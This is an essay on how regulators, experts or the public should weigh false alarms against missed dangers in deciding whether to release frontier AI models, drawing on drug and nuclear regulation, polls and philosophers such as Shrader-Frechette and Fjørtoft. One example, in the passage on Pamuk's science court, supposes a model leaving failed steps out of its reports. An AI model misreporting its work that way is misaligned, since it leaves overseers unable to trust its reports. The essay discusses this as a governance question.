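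Drug regulators also have to balance the risk of rejecting a medicine that works, their equivalent of a false alarm, against the risk of approving one that doesn't. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat computed the error rates that would minimise expected harm for diseases of different severity. Suppose that taking a useless drug does a patient 4 units of harm through side effects and lost time, whatever the disease. Going without a useful drug does 1 unit of harm if the disease is a mild rash and 20 if it is usually fatal. To minimise expected harm, the regulator should reject the rash treatment if the probability that it is useless exceeds 20%, but reject the treatment for the fatal disease only if that probability exceeds 83%. A regulator who demanded equally strong evidence for both drugs would be too lenient with the rash treatment or too strict with the other.

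The calculation shows that a regulator can systematically adjust the weights to the case. It does not by itself show that experts should choose the units, which could come from doctors, officials or patients' own stated preferences. Adjusting the weights is harder for AI. A drug usually has a short list of approved uses, while the same AI model may help one person study cancer and another write advertisements, and the regulator has to make one release decision for all these uses.

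### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked how AI could borrow from these industries. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. But the companies that had published thresholds had defined them by what an AI system can do, not by how much risk they would accept.

A risk threshold would state directly how much risk is acceptable. It might forbid any release that raised the annual probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages. If a company fixes the acceptable level of risk before it sees the test results, it cannot talk itself into accepting a higher one afterwards. The same level can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that safety spending goes where it prevents the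 most harm. And a regulator that sets only the level of risk can let companies find the cheapest way of meeting it.

They also warn that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably, and that a company that has to stay below a fixed limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors, and that each estimate be split among several people. One assessor might judge how much a model helps an attacker to design a biological weapon, and another how much it helps with obtaining the materials. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the final figure. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

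Companies can start defining risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. The harms fall on society and not just on the company. Choosing a threshold also means deciding how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

This is a good argument for preferring regulators to companies, but it does not show that regulators may choose the weights without consulting anyone else. Koessler and colleagues do not say that they may. They call for a discussion about how much risk society is willing to accept, and mention public consultation as one way to involve other people in the decision. On that reading, the regulator writes and enforces the threshold, but its authority to choose it comes at least partly from the public.

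Regulators have been slow to take up the role. Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's Code of Practice sets a risk threshold for companies. After the 2024 paper, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion. Some participants doubted that the older industries' approach would work for AI, because AI systems change quickly and have many uses, and there are few records of past accidents. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Participants also warned that a numerical risk threshold can hide the value judgements behind it.

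*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that there was still no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, including on the criteria for acceptable risk.

### Whose willingness to pay

The value of a statistical life depends on what people would pay for safety, and rich people can pay more than poor people. Poor people often live in polluted areas because they cannot afford to live elsewhere, and it would be perverse to conclude that they mind pollution less. Shrader-Frechette (2005) sets out this objection in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* before replying to it.

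Viscusi answers that agencies generally use one average value for everybody. He cites his own study, in which that average was 1.9 times the value for a worker at the 10th percentile of income. If all 500 victims in the retraining example were workers at that income level, and the regulator used those workers' willingness to pay, the cost ratio would fall from 73 to 44 at a 3% discount rate, and the release threshold would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%. Using the average therefore gives poorer people more protection than their own willingness to pay would justify.

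Using an average is a fair reply to the charge that agencies count poor people's lives for less. But willingness to pay does not itself justify an average, and if anything supports a separate value for each income group. Agencies use one figure for everyone because that seems fairer, or because the alternative would be politically impossible. Either way, one of the most important numbers in the calculation rests on a judgement about equality that does not come from economics.

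A related objection is that the standard test for adding up a policy's gains and losses ignores who receives them. A policy passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never do. An AI release would therefore pass if it brought $300 million of gains to shareholders and subscribers and $200 million of expected harm to people who have never used the product. As Cordes notes, the calculation counts a dollar of cost or benefit the same whoever receives it.

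The 2023 version of Circular A-4 would have let agencies give a dollar more weight when it went to a poorer person. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends such weights as a workable way to remove a bias against people on low incomes. Cordes and Viscusi opposed them. Cordes would publish the ordinary total, show separately which groups gain and lose, and leave the weighting of those effects to "decision-makers and the political process". That is a sensible division of labour, but it gives experts a smaller role than the technocratic account does.

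### Panic or a different value

Defenders of expert review say that it protects people from panic. Linnerooth-Buyer gives a reason to doubt that every departure from the experts' calculations is a mistake. Two of her examples involve a group of 1,000 people. In one, each person has a separate one-in-1,000 chance of dying, as they might from heart disease. In the other, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a single disaster kills them all. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is one. An agency that wants only to save as many lives as possible would spend the same to prevent either.

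Many people would rather prevent the disaster. They may dislike the idea of a whole community dying at once, or of a single event beyond their control deciding everyone's fate. Linnerooth-Buyer accepts that people's choices about risk are often inconsistent, but argues that this should not disqualify their concerns from shaping policy. An expert can correct someone who thinks that plane crashes kill more people than smoking, but someone who knows the figures and still thinks that 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 separate deaths has made no factual error.

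The difference matters a great deal for AI because some of the worst dangers, such as a loss of control, would affect everyone at once. An agency that counted only expected deaths would set a lower cost ratio for these dangers than much of the public might want. It could defend that choice, but not by claiming that the public had misunderstood the risk. Fjørtoft has a similar worry about agencies that base their authority on technical competence alone.

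### When nobody knows the probability

Cost-benefit review can produce a precise threshold even if nobody has a precise probability to compare with it. Break-even analysis still works when all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If they run from 5% to 20%, the regulator in the retraining example can require the safeguard without knowing which estimate is right. The method is little help when the estimates fall on both sides.

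Viscusi advises agencies to use the mean estimate of a risk rather than the upper bound, and to publish the lower bound whenever they publish the upper one. This is good advice because a regulator who wants to be cautious can choose a high cost ratio, which critics can see and dispute. Inflating the probability as well would count the same caution twice.

But a mean is hard to calculate when the experts may have misunderstood the danger altogether. Suppose the regulator's best analysis of a model gives a 0.5% probability that it is dangerous. The regulator also thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis has missed something important, in which case the probability would be 20%. The mean is then 2.45%, high enough to require retraining at any of the discount rates in the table. Two guesses, the 10% and the 20%, account for 2 of those 2.45 percentage points. Another regulator could make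 different guesses, release the model and claim to have followed the same method.

Some industries manage with less precise risk estimates by using two thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe the British rules for nuclear plants, under which an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A regulator using this scheme for AI would need to estimate the risk only well enough to place it in one of the three bands. In the middle band, though, the regulator would still have to choose a cost ratio to define "grossly disproportionate".

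### Shrader-Frechette's reply to the critics

Shrader-Frechette has spent much of her career criticising how experts assess risk, but she still defends cost-benefit analysis. She grants that it makes life look more exact than it is, but argues that critics have to offer something better. A society cannot remove every risk or afford to save every life. If it refuses to add up costs and benefits, it still makes trade-offs, but without knowing what they are. Critics who appeal to wisdom or intuition do not say whose intuition should prevail when people disagree. She adds that she knows of no economist who has proposed using the analysis as the only basis for a decision.

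She answers the moral objections by arguing that the method can accommodate almost any values. If people think that future generations have the same rights as the living, analysts can use a discount rate of zero. They can count a risk as worse when it falls unfairly on one group, or give extra weight to the worst-off. They can even assign a value of minus infinity to an outcome that violates someone's rights, which would rule out any policy that might cause it. In her view, the trouble comes from people, including Starr, who use the method with one set of values and then call the result objective.

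Her defence of the method is convincing, and the retraining example supports it. Without the calculation, a regulator might never have noticed that the choice between 3% and 7% could decide the case. But if the method accepts almost any values, skill in using it does not entitle analysts to choose those values, so her defence gives the technocratic account little support.

Shrader-Frechette's remedy is to have groups with different ethical and methodological assumptions each analyze the same decision. She reports that Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, have tried this successfully. For an AI release, one team might use a discount rate of zero and count harm to non-users double, while another followed the 2003 guidance. Readers could then see how much the conclusion depended on the values and how much on the evidence. If the teams reached different cost ratios, someone would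 still have to choose between them, and expertise would not entitle either team to make that choice.

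## The case for the public as a whole

If expertise entitles nobody to choose between rival sets of values, the people who have to live with the choice could make it themselves. The main argument for this democratic account starts from the fact that a release threshold binds everyone. Nobody can opt out of the risk when a company releases a dangerous system, and patients have to wait longer for a medicine that a cancelled system would have helped to find. When people disagree about values but have to share a single decision, political equality gives each of them an equal say in it.

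Some people may have better moral judgement than others, but there is no test for it, and people who disagree about the weights would also disagree about whose judgement is better.

Citizens can have an equal say without a referendum on every model. They could elect a legislature that writes a cost ratio into law, or one that tells an agency how to find out what ratio the public would want.

### Pamuk and the all-affected principle

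Most modern governments divide the work between politicians, who choose the goals, and experts, who find the means. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk calls this the "dominant twentieth-century solution to the problem of expertise". The division fails if, as Rudner and Douglas argued, experts cannot do their share without making value judgements. Douglas would have scientists use their own values in those judgements. Pamuk criticises this answer, and Fjørtoft, citing that criticism, calls the answer too contingent for public bodies. A country's cost ratio would depend on who happened to be working at the agency.

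Pamuk proposes a "science court", in which experts argue opposing sides of a disputed question. If a model had left failed steps out of its reports, one team might argue that this was deception and another that it was sloppiness. Unlike an elected minister who receives only the final probability, listeners would learn how much it depended on which interpretation was chosen.

The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, also supports the democratic account. Shrader-Frechette (1995), in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, uses it to argue for public involvement in risk assessment. She writes that people whose interests might be harmed have a right to help decide how to protect them, even if they may be wrong.

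The all-affected principle can conflict with political equality, which gives each citizen of a country one vote, because it would include affected foreigners and leave out unaffected citizens. It is also harder to apply, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Those affected could be people whose accounts a released model misuses or people whom a cancelled model would have helped, and nobody can list either group beforehand. The natural solution is to include everyone who might be affected. For a danger such as losing control of a powerful AI system, that means nearly everyone alive.

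### Fjørtoft's argument about unelected agencies

Democracies give many decisions to unelected bodies, such as central banks and medicines regulators. Fjørtoft asks what makes their power legitimate. Defenders of their independence usually give two reasons. The first is that independence makes promises more credible. A politician may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election and cause inflation after it, so people have more reason to believe a promise of stable prices from an independent bank. The second is that specialists are more likely to get technical questions right without political interference. In 2002 the European Commission praised EU agencies on both grounds, for decisions "based on purely technical evaluations" and free of political influence.

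Fjørtoft calls this technical legitimacy. It requires a common good that nobody seriously disputes, experts who know how to achieve it, and a way of working that keeps values out. He argues that an agency cannot justify its authority by claiming to be value-free, because the argument from inductive risk applies to its staff as much as to scientists.

Some defenders of independent agencies limit the claim to decisions that make some people better off and nobody worse off, such as setting product safety standards. Critics usually reply that such decisions are rare. Fjørtoft adds that nobody can be sure beforehand that a decision will have this result, even when it looks as if it will. Regulators have reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate, although product safety is supposed to be among the most technical subjects they handle.

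Fjørtoft argues that the more inductive risk an institution runs, the more democratic input into its values it needs to be legitimate. He measures inductive risk by uncertainty, meaning how likely the institution's experts are to be wrong, and by the consequences of their errors. Those consequences depend on how serious the subject is and how much power the institution has over it, since a body that makes decisions can do more damage than one that only gives advice.

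At the low end, an agency with a narrow task and well-established science may need only to publish its value judgements so that others can examine them. Fjørtoft puts central banks in the middle, although many economists would put them lower. The usual case for their independence relies on the theory that keeping inflation down does not reduce employment in the long run. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller estimate that, if the theory is wrong, a policy of zero inflation could put 2.3 million Americans out of work and cost over $400 billion a year. Canada's central bank put stable prices above everything else in the 1990s, and the policy caused or worsened a recession. Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks have taken on more tasks, so their mistakes can do more harm. Fjørtoft would let them stay independent, but wants them to take the public's values into account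 openly instead of presenting every choice as a matter of price stability.

Fjørtoft's example of high inductive risk is Frontex, the EU's border agency. Migration is hard to predict, and the agency itself warns in its documents against giving decision-makers a false sense of precision. Yet its assessments can lead to border interventions that directly affect migrants. Frontex defends its authority by appealing to neutral expertise, which Fjørtoft finds inadequate for an agency that has so much power and makes such uncertain predictions. He would keep the agency but wants strong procedures for bringing democratic values into its analysis as well as its operations.

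### Where frontier AI falls on the scale

Experts disagree about the danger from AI far more than economists disagree about inflation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two leading AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The consequences could also be very serious. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the judgements of more than 270 experts, who rated each risk anonymously over several rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They judged 18 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

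Anyone who decides whether to release a frontier model therefore belongs at the high end of Fjørtoft's scale, probably beyond Frontex. An AI agency with the power to block releases could not justify its cost ratio by its staff's qualifications and would need a procedure for bringing in the public's values. Fjørtoft writes only about public bodies, but developers seem to be in a weaker position still, because nobody delegated the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI, whereas elected governments gave Frontex its powers. However, Fjørtoft's measure averages over everything an institution does, so an agency that also handled every minor chatbot update would score lower than one that dealt only with the most capable models.

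Placing a danger on the scale requires judging how uncertain and how serious it is, and those judgements could also be wrong. Fjørtoft replies that he is offering a way to assess whether institutions are legitimate, not instructions for officials. This reply is only partly satisfying, because a government designing an AI agency would have to decide how much public input to require. But frontier AI is so high on the scale that even a large error in placing it would make little difference.

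Another objection is that high stakes are a reason to keep the public out, just as nobody wants a referendum on the design of a nuclear reactor. Fjørtoft answers that independence is different from freedom from values. An agency can do its technical work without political interference and still use a cost ratio that comes from the public.

### Weighing errors without voting on facts

On this view, the public's values help determine how much evidence is enough, but a vote cannot determine what the evidence shows. Voters might set the maximum acceptable probability of danger at 1%, and evaluators would then have to find out whether a particular model's probability was 4% or 0.4%. If voters declared the model safe because they wanted to use it, they would be giving values the direct role that Douglas rules out.

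Shrader-Frechette also says that members of the public should not make scientific judgements. She compares them to a patient whose doctor recommends one procedure but admits to being uncertain about it. The patient may rationally choose another that is thought to be riskier, because it is more comfortable or has a shorter recovery, without disputing the doctor's medical judgement.

Value choices are harder to separate from factual ones when they arise during an assessment, as with the borderline slides of rat liver. The public cannot vote on each slide. Fjørtoft wants the agency's experts to make such choices using what the philosopher Andrew Schroeder calls democratic values, those of the public and its representatives. The experts would first have to find out what those values are, and Schroeder suggests opinion surveys as one method.

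### What the polls of 2026 asked

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties were worried about the speed, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

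Support for stopping altogether depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults two weeks earlier, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to carry on. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. A legislator could find a majority for or against a pause by choosing between these polls.

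None of these answers gives a cost ratio. Quinnipiac did not specify how much slower development would be or how much danger the standards would remove. Someone who would accept a month's delay but not ten years could still be among the 86%. The answer "too fast" is no more precise, because it depends on how likely people think the danger is as well as on how they weigh false alarms against missed dangers. Three imaginary respondents illustrate the problem.

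| | Probability of danger they expect | Cost ratio | Release threshold | Is AI developing too fast? | Decision if testers find a 4% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 9 | 10% | Yes | Release |
| Ben | 2% | 99 | 1% | Yes | Hold back |
| Carla | 0.5% | 99 | 1% | No | Hold back |

Anna and Ben would give a pollster the same answer, but they would disagree about whether to release a system once both accepted the testers' figure. Ben and Carla would give different answers even though they have the same cost ratio. A government therefore could not work out the public's loss weights from the share of people who said yes.

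A useful survey question has to state the probability and what people would gain or lose. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of the 933 respondents to one such Australian survey would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. They therefore consider a catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as giving up both benefits. Giving up a single AI model would usually be a much smaller loss. If it were a thousandth as bad, the same people would consider a catastrophe more than 99,000 times as bad as giving up the model, and would hold the model back at a risk of about one in 100,000.

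In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Accepting the delay for a reduction of 4.5 percentage points implies that these respondents consider a catastrophe at least 22 times as bad as the delay. These answers are much closer to loss weights than anything in the American polls. Still, it is hard to know how seriously people took the trade. Even 50-year delays had majority support, and many respondents would die before such a delay ended.

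The survey also found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. If the half who did not refuse the 1% risk would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample expected airline-level safety and would also have accepted a 1% risk. They may have been thinking of ordinary AI products in the first case and of an extraordinary reward in the second. If so, their answers were consistent, but no single threshold would represent both.

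### The Sanders-Casar bill

A legislature can also set the relative weight of false alarms and missed dangers without naming a ratio. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. SmarterArticles describes it as a complete ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a pause in frontier development. The penalties would follow those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) adds that the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

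Supporters of a ban need not believe that a missed danger is infinitely worse than a false alarm, even though a ban sets the release threshold at zero. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in September that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. If every superintelligent system had at least that probability of being dangerous, a cost ratio of 9 would be enough to justify holding all of them back, and even the developer in the earlier example would agree. A legislator who put the probability at one in a million would need a ratio of about a million to support the same ban.

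The bill therefore combines a judgement about values with a judgement about facts. If researchers later found a way to make superintelligence safe, the ban would remain until Congress changed it. By Fjørtoft's distinction, Congress would do better to set the threshold and let an agency estimate the probability. But a threshold is of little use when expert estimates range from zero to 99%, and a ban can work without an estimate.

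It would still need experts, though, to decide which systems count as superintelligent or have the precursor traits. A longer list of traits would catch more dangerous systems but also stop more that are safe enough. Whoever wrote and interpreted the list would again be trading false alarms against missed dangers.

Congress would at least have to vote on the ban in public. In June 2026 a US government export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to a model soon after releasing it. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) notes that officials gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and later lifted the restrictions. Voters had elected the government but could not know what threshold it had used.

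### Uninformed and changing opinions

Many people know little about AI policy. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or National AI Plan. Opinions also shift. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% to 61% after 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. If the weights followed public opinion, developers could face a new threshold after every election.

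The democratic account has a fairly strong answer to this. Knowing an agency's name has little to do with judging how many months of delay to a medicine are worth accepting to prevent a death. Liberals have become more worried that humanity will end, but they have probably not changed their minds about how bad that would be. Their worry is a belief about probability, which would not enter the weights under Fjørtoft's scheme. Expert weights have not been very stable either, as the changes to Circular A-4 showed.

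People need some facts to weigh losses sensibly, including what they would lose through a delay. Politico's pollsters described one such loss as letting other countries get ahead. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on the poll, 43% found this acceptable for the sake of safer systems, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. That 43% is far below Quinnipiac's 86%. A pollster who leaves the losses vague will make the public look more cautious than it would be if people had to bear them. One way to reduce the problem is to use citizens' assemblies, which give a small group time and evidence before they decide.

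### Lobbying and weak preferences

Even well-informed public preferences may have little effect on a legislature. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in the weights given to false alarms and missed dangers, while voters have many other things to think about. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that organisers called the largest specifically about AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. A politician looking for votes might therefore pass strict rules on chatbots for children and let the companies set the weights for loss of control.

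Companies also help write the laws, as Anthropic's draft bill illustrates. Austin gives an example of how close officials and the industry can become. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, revealed that his agency was investigating several AI companies. Days later, President Trump appointed him to a task force managing the government's relations with the same companies. Voters who dislike this may not know whom to support, because 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, according to Labow.

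Capture is a serious problem for the democratic account, but it does not favour the alternatives. An agency can be captured too, and developers who set the weights themselves can serve their own interests without capturing anyone. A threshold written into a statute is at least public, so journalists and rival candidates can find out who voted to raise it.

### National voters and a worldwide danger

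The most capable models come from American companies, but Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the US Congress decided how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, people everywhere would be affected. This would violate the all-affected principle, and political equality among Americans doesn't justify it to anyone else. Frontex has the same problem, since the migrants who suffer from its errors cannot vote for the governments that oversee it.

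National voters may also count losses that don't matter to outsiders. An American who wants the United States to lead in AI would count losing that lead as part of the cost of a false alarm, which lowers the cost ratio. For someone in Kenya, it may not be a loss, although a missed danger could harm them just as much.

Defenders of the democratic account can say that a decision by 4% of humanity is still better than one by a few executives, and that governments could agree on common weights by treaty. The Australian survey suggests that people in another country might accept a good deal of caution. It is much less clear what to do if the publics of two countries wanted very different thresholds, because a model released in one could harm people in both.

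### When a majority exposes a minority

Equal votes can produce unfair weights even if everyone affected lives in the same country. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether to release a system. If it is safe, each of its 600 users gains 1 unit. If it is dangerous, the users are unharmed but each of the other 400 people loses 100 units. The group as a whole forgoes 600 units in a false alarm and loses 40,000 in a missed danger. The cost ratio is therefore about 67, and the system should be released only if the probability that it is dangerous is below about 1.5%. But if the users vote in their own interests, their majority will release it even if it is very likely to be dangerous.

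A majority can also be too cautious. Healthy people, with little to gain from medical AI, might vote to weight missed dangers far more heavily than false alarms and leave patients with a rare disease waiting for a treatment.

Voters are often less selfish than this, and many would refuse to gain 1 unit by putting a neighbour at risk of losing 100. In ordinary politics, a person who loses one vote may also win the next, but that helps little if the same people are exposed every time, for example because they live near the infrastructure that an AI-assisted cyberattack would disable. Courts can protect some of their rights from the majority, but within those limits a majority of 600 can still set the loss weights for the other 400.

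## Shrader-Frechette's case for the people at risk

In that vote, 600 people who faced no danger outvoted the 400 who did. Shrader-Frechette thinks people in the position of the 400 have the strongest claim to protection and to a say in the decision. In *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, whoever wants to expose the public to it should have to justify doing so.

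One of her examples is the fungicide ethylene dibromide. American assessors established in 1973 that it causes cancer, but regulating it took more than a decade. Meanwhile it got into bread, flour and cereal in quantities that assessors predicted would cause up to 200,000 cancers a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency announced limits, the industry switched to methyl bromide, a close chemical relative that was still unregulated. Shrader-Frechette thought that it almost certainly caused cancer too, and that people would go on eating it for the ten more years regulators would need to act.

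### Industry risk and public risk

Shrader-Frechette's "industry risk" is the chance of a false alarm, and her "public risk" is the chance of a missed danger. The philosopher C. West Churchman had called these "producer risk" and "consumer risk".

Shrader-Frechette thinks that assessors tend to protect industry, even when they are honest. Scientists learn to avoid claiming an effect that isn't there, so they want replication and statistical significance before they accept that a chemical is harmful. Many assessors also have close ties to the industry whose products they judge. Assessors cannot identify every hazard, and they usually count the risk from those they miss as zero. And because they multiply the harm of each outcome by its estimated probability, a disaster with a low estimated probability hardly affects their conclusion, however unreliable the estimate is.

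In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on steel mills' coke-oven emissions, which cause lung cancer. Assessors working for the steel industry replied that even the agency's upper estimate was only one extra cancer per 1,000 residents over their lifetimes, a 2% increase that they said was too small for epidemiology to detect. Shrader-Frechette points out that the government typically regulates any risk of death above one in a million, a thousand times lower. She also denies that the increase was undetectable, but the industry was probably right about that. Random variation can easily hide a rise from 50 to 51 cancers per 1,000 people unless a study follows hundreds of thousands of people. That rise would still mean 100 extra cancers in a town of 100,000. An assessor who treats an undetectable harm as no harm demands very strong evidence and leaves the residents to bear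 the risk. A test of whether a chatbot helps novices to make a pathogen could miss a real effect in the same way if it used only a few dozen volunteers.

### Why laboratories and criminal courts are poor models

Shrader-Frechette accepts that in pure science it makes sense to assume there is no effect until the evidence shows one, because the aim is to avoid adding false claims to what people think they know. A regulator deciding about a fungicide must also consider the people who will eat it, including whether it is fair to expose them and whether they have agreed. The standard of evidence that suits pure science may be wrong for that decision.

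Shrader-Frechette argues that the reasoning behind the presumption of innocence supports a presumption against a dangerous technology, although industry might use the same principle to argue that a technology is innocent until proven guilty. She says criminal courts have a strict standard of proof because the defendant is vulnerable. A defendant can lose their freedom or their life, which is more than anyone else is likely to lose from a wrong verdict. In a dispute about a dangerous technology, she argues, the public is the vulnerable party. People know less about the danger than the company does and have less money to protect themselves, and if they fall ill they have to prove what caused it. Civil courts don't support industry's case either, because they favour neither error.

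### Five reasons to give the public's danger more weight

Shrader-Frechette gives eight reasons for putting the public first, though she does not number them and some overlap. Five are about the kind of danger the public faces.

Shrader-Frechette begins by claiming that protecting people from harm matters more than making them better off. She cites Jeremy Bentham, who thought governments should mainly protect people from suffering and leave them to provide for their own enjoyment. If that is right, the benefits of a new technology count for less than harms of the same size.

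Shrader-Frechette also argues from fairness that the companies that make and use a risky technology should bear most of its risks and costs, because they get most of its benefits. How far this is true of AI depends on who gains from it.

The public also needs more protection than industry does, because officials often deny that there is a problem. In 1973 a toxic chemical called PBB got into cattle feed in Michigan, and nine million people ate contaminated meat. There was strong evidence of contamination that September, but local newspapers took two more years to publish detailed articles, and the big Detroit papers took four. When reporters checked the farmers' stories with the state's agriculture department, it told them the stories were false.

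Her fourth reason is that people have rights to due process and bodily security. They can protect themselves by saving enough to cover a loss, shifting it to an insurer or whoever caused it, or preventing it. Only prevention keeps them from being hurt. Her fifth reason is that money cannot compensate for some harms, such as death, so nobody should impose a significant risk of such harm on people who have not freely agreed to it.

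### Three reasons to let the public decide

The other three reasons concern who should make the decision. Doctors may not experiment on people without their free and informed consent, and Shrader-Frechette thinks the same principle should protect people from risky technologies. She adds that economists already accept a version of this principle for shoppers, who may spend their money as they like even if they make mistakes.

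She also argues that experts who override public fears cannot claim to be doing it for the public's own good. John Stuart Mill allowed interference with a person's choices only to protect others or to stop someone from selling himself into slavery. Ordinary paternalists want to give people more protection than they ask for, but in her view experts who dismiss the public's fears want to give them less, largely for the benefit of industry.

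Her last, practical reason is that people whom the authorities ignore may refuse to cooperate. Michigan residents, for example, scattered nails on the highways to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle near them. This is a good reason to consult people, but it does little to establish who is entitled to set the loss weights, because a powerful company can cause trouble too.

Together, the eight reasons are meant to establish only a prima facie duty, one that holds unless someone shows a good enough reason to set it aside. Shrader-Frechette says the decision must depend partly on the benefits in each case, but she wants to fix the burden of proof in advance. A developer would have to show why people should bear the risk of a new AI system, and if it could not, the system would stay off the market.

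A regulator can learn from this which error to worry about more, but not how much more, because cost ratios of 2 and 2,000 would both favour the public. Her test for rebutting the presumption is also very demanding, since she allows unequal treatment only if it benefits everyone, including the people treated worse. The 400 people in the vote gain nothing from the system, so under this test the other 600 could not justify releasing it, however small the danger, unless they shared their gains.

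### Avoiding the worst case

A study by the Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation and another by the Union of Concerned Scientists agreed on how likely nuclear accidents were and how much harm they would do, but the first supported nuclear power and the second opposed it. Shrader-Frechette traces the disagreement to their decision rules. The Ford-Mitre team chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists chose the option whose worst outcome was least bad, a rule called maximin.

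The economist John Harsanyi defended expected utility even when nobody knows the probabilities. He imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. Because the flight to Chicago might crash, a person following maximin would take the New York job, and Harsanyi thought this absurd. When no evidence made one possibility more likely than another, he treated them as equally probable.

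Shrader-Frechette replies that Harsanyi's traveller is choosing a risk for himself and knows it is tiny, whereas a government that approves a new technology chooses risks for other people and may have no idea how large they are. She also objects to Harsanyi's focus on average welfare. Suppose 900 people have 90 units of well-being each, while 100 workers who do all the dangerous jobs have 1 each, for an average of 81.1. If everyone took turns at the dangerous work and had 35 units, the average would be far lower, but many people would think that society fairer.

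Her main example against assuming equal probabilities uses invented values for keeping or closing nuclear plants.

| | Operators are careless | Operators are careful | Expected utility if carelessness is 50% likely | Expected utility if carelessness is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plants | −200 | 250 | 25 | −20 |
| Close the plants | 10 | 30 | 20 | 18 |

A government that knows nothing about the operators and assumes a 50% chance of carelessness will keep the plants open. If the true figure is 60%, this choice is disastrous, because an accident could kill more than 100,000 people. Under maximin, the government would close the plants in either case, because the worst outcome of closing them (10) is better than the worst outcome of keeping them open (−200).

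The example is a good argument against treating ignorance as a 50% probability, but it is less persuasive against expected utility, which gives the right answer once the probability is right. Much of the disaster in the example also comes from its odd loss values. Closing the plants when the operators are careful loses 220 units (250 − 30), and keeping them when the operators are careless loses 210 (10 + 200). A missed danger that could kill more than 100,000 people is therefore treated as slightly less bad than a false alarm, and the government should close the plants only if the chance of carelessness is above 51%. If a missed danger were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 9%, and even a government that assumed a 50% chance of carelessness would close them.

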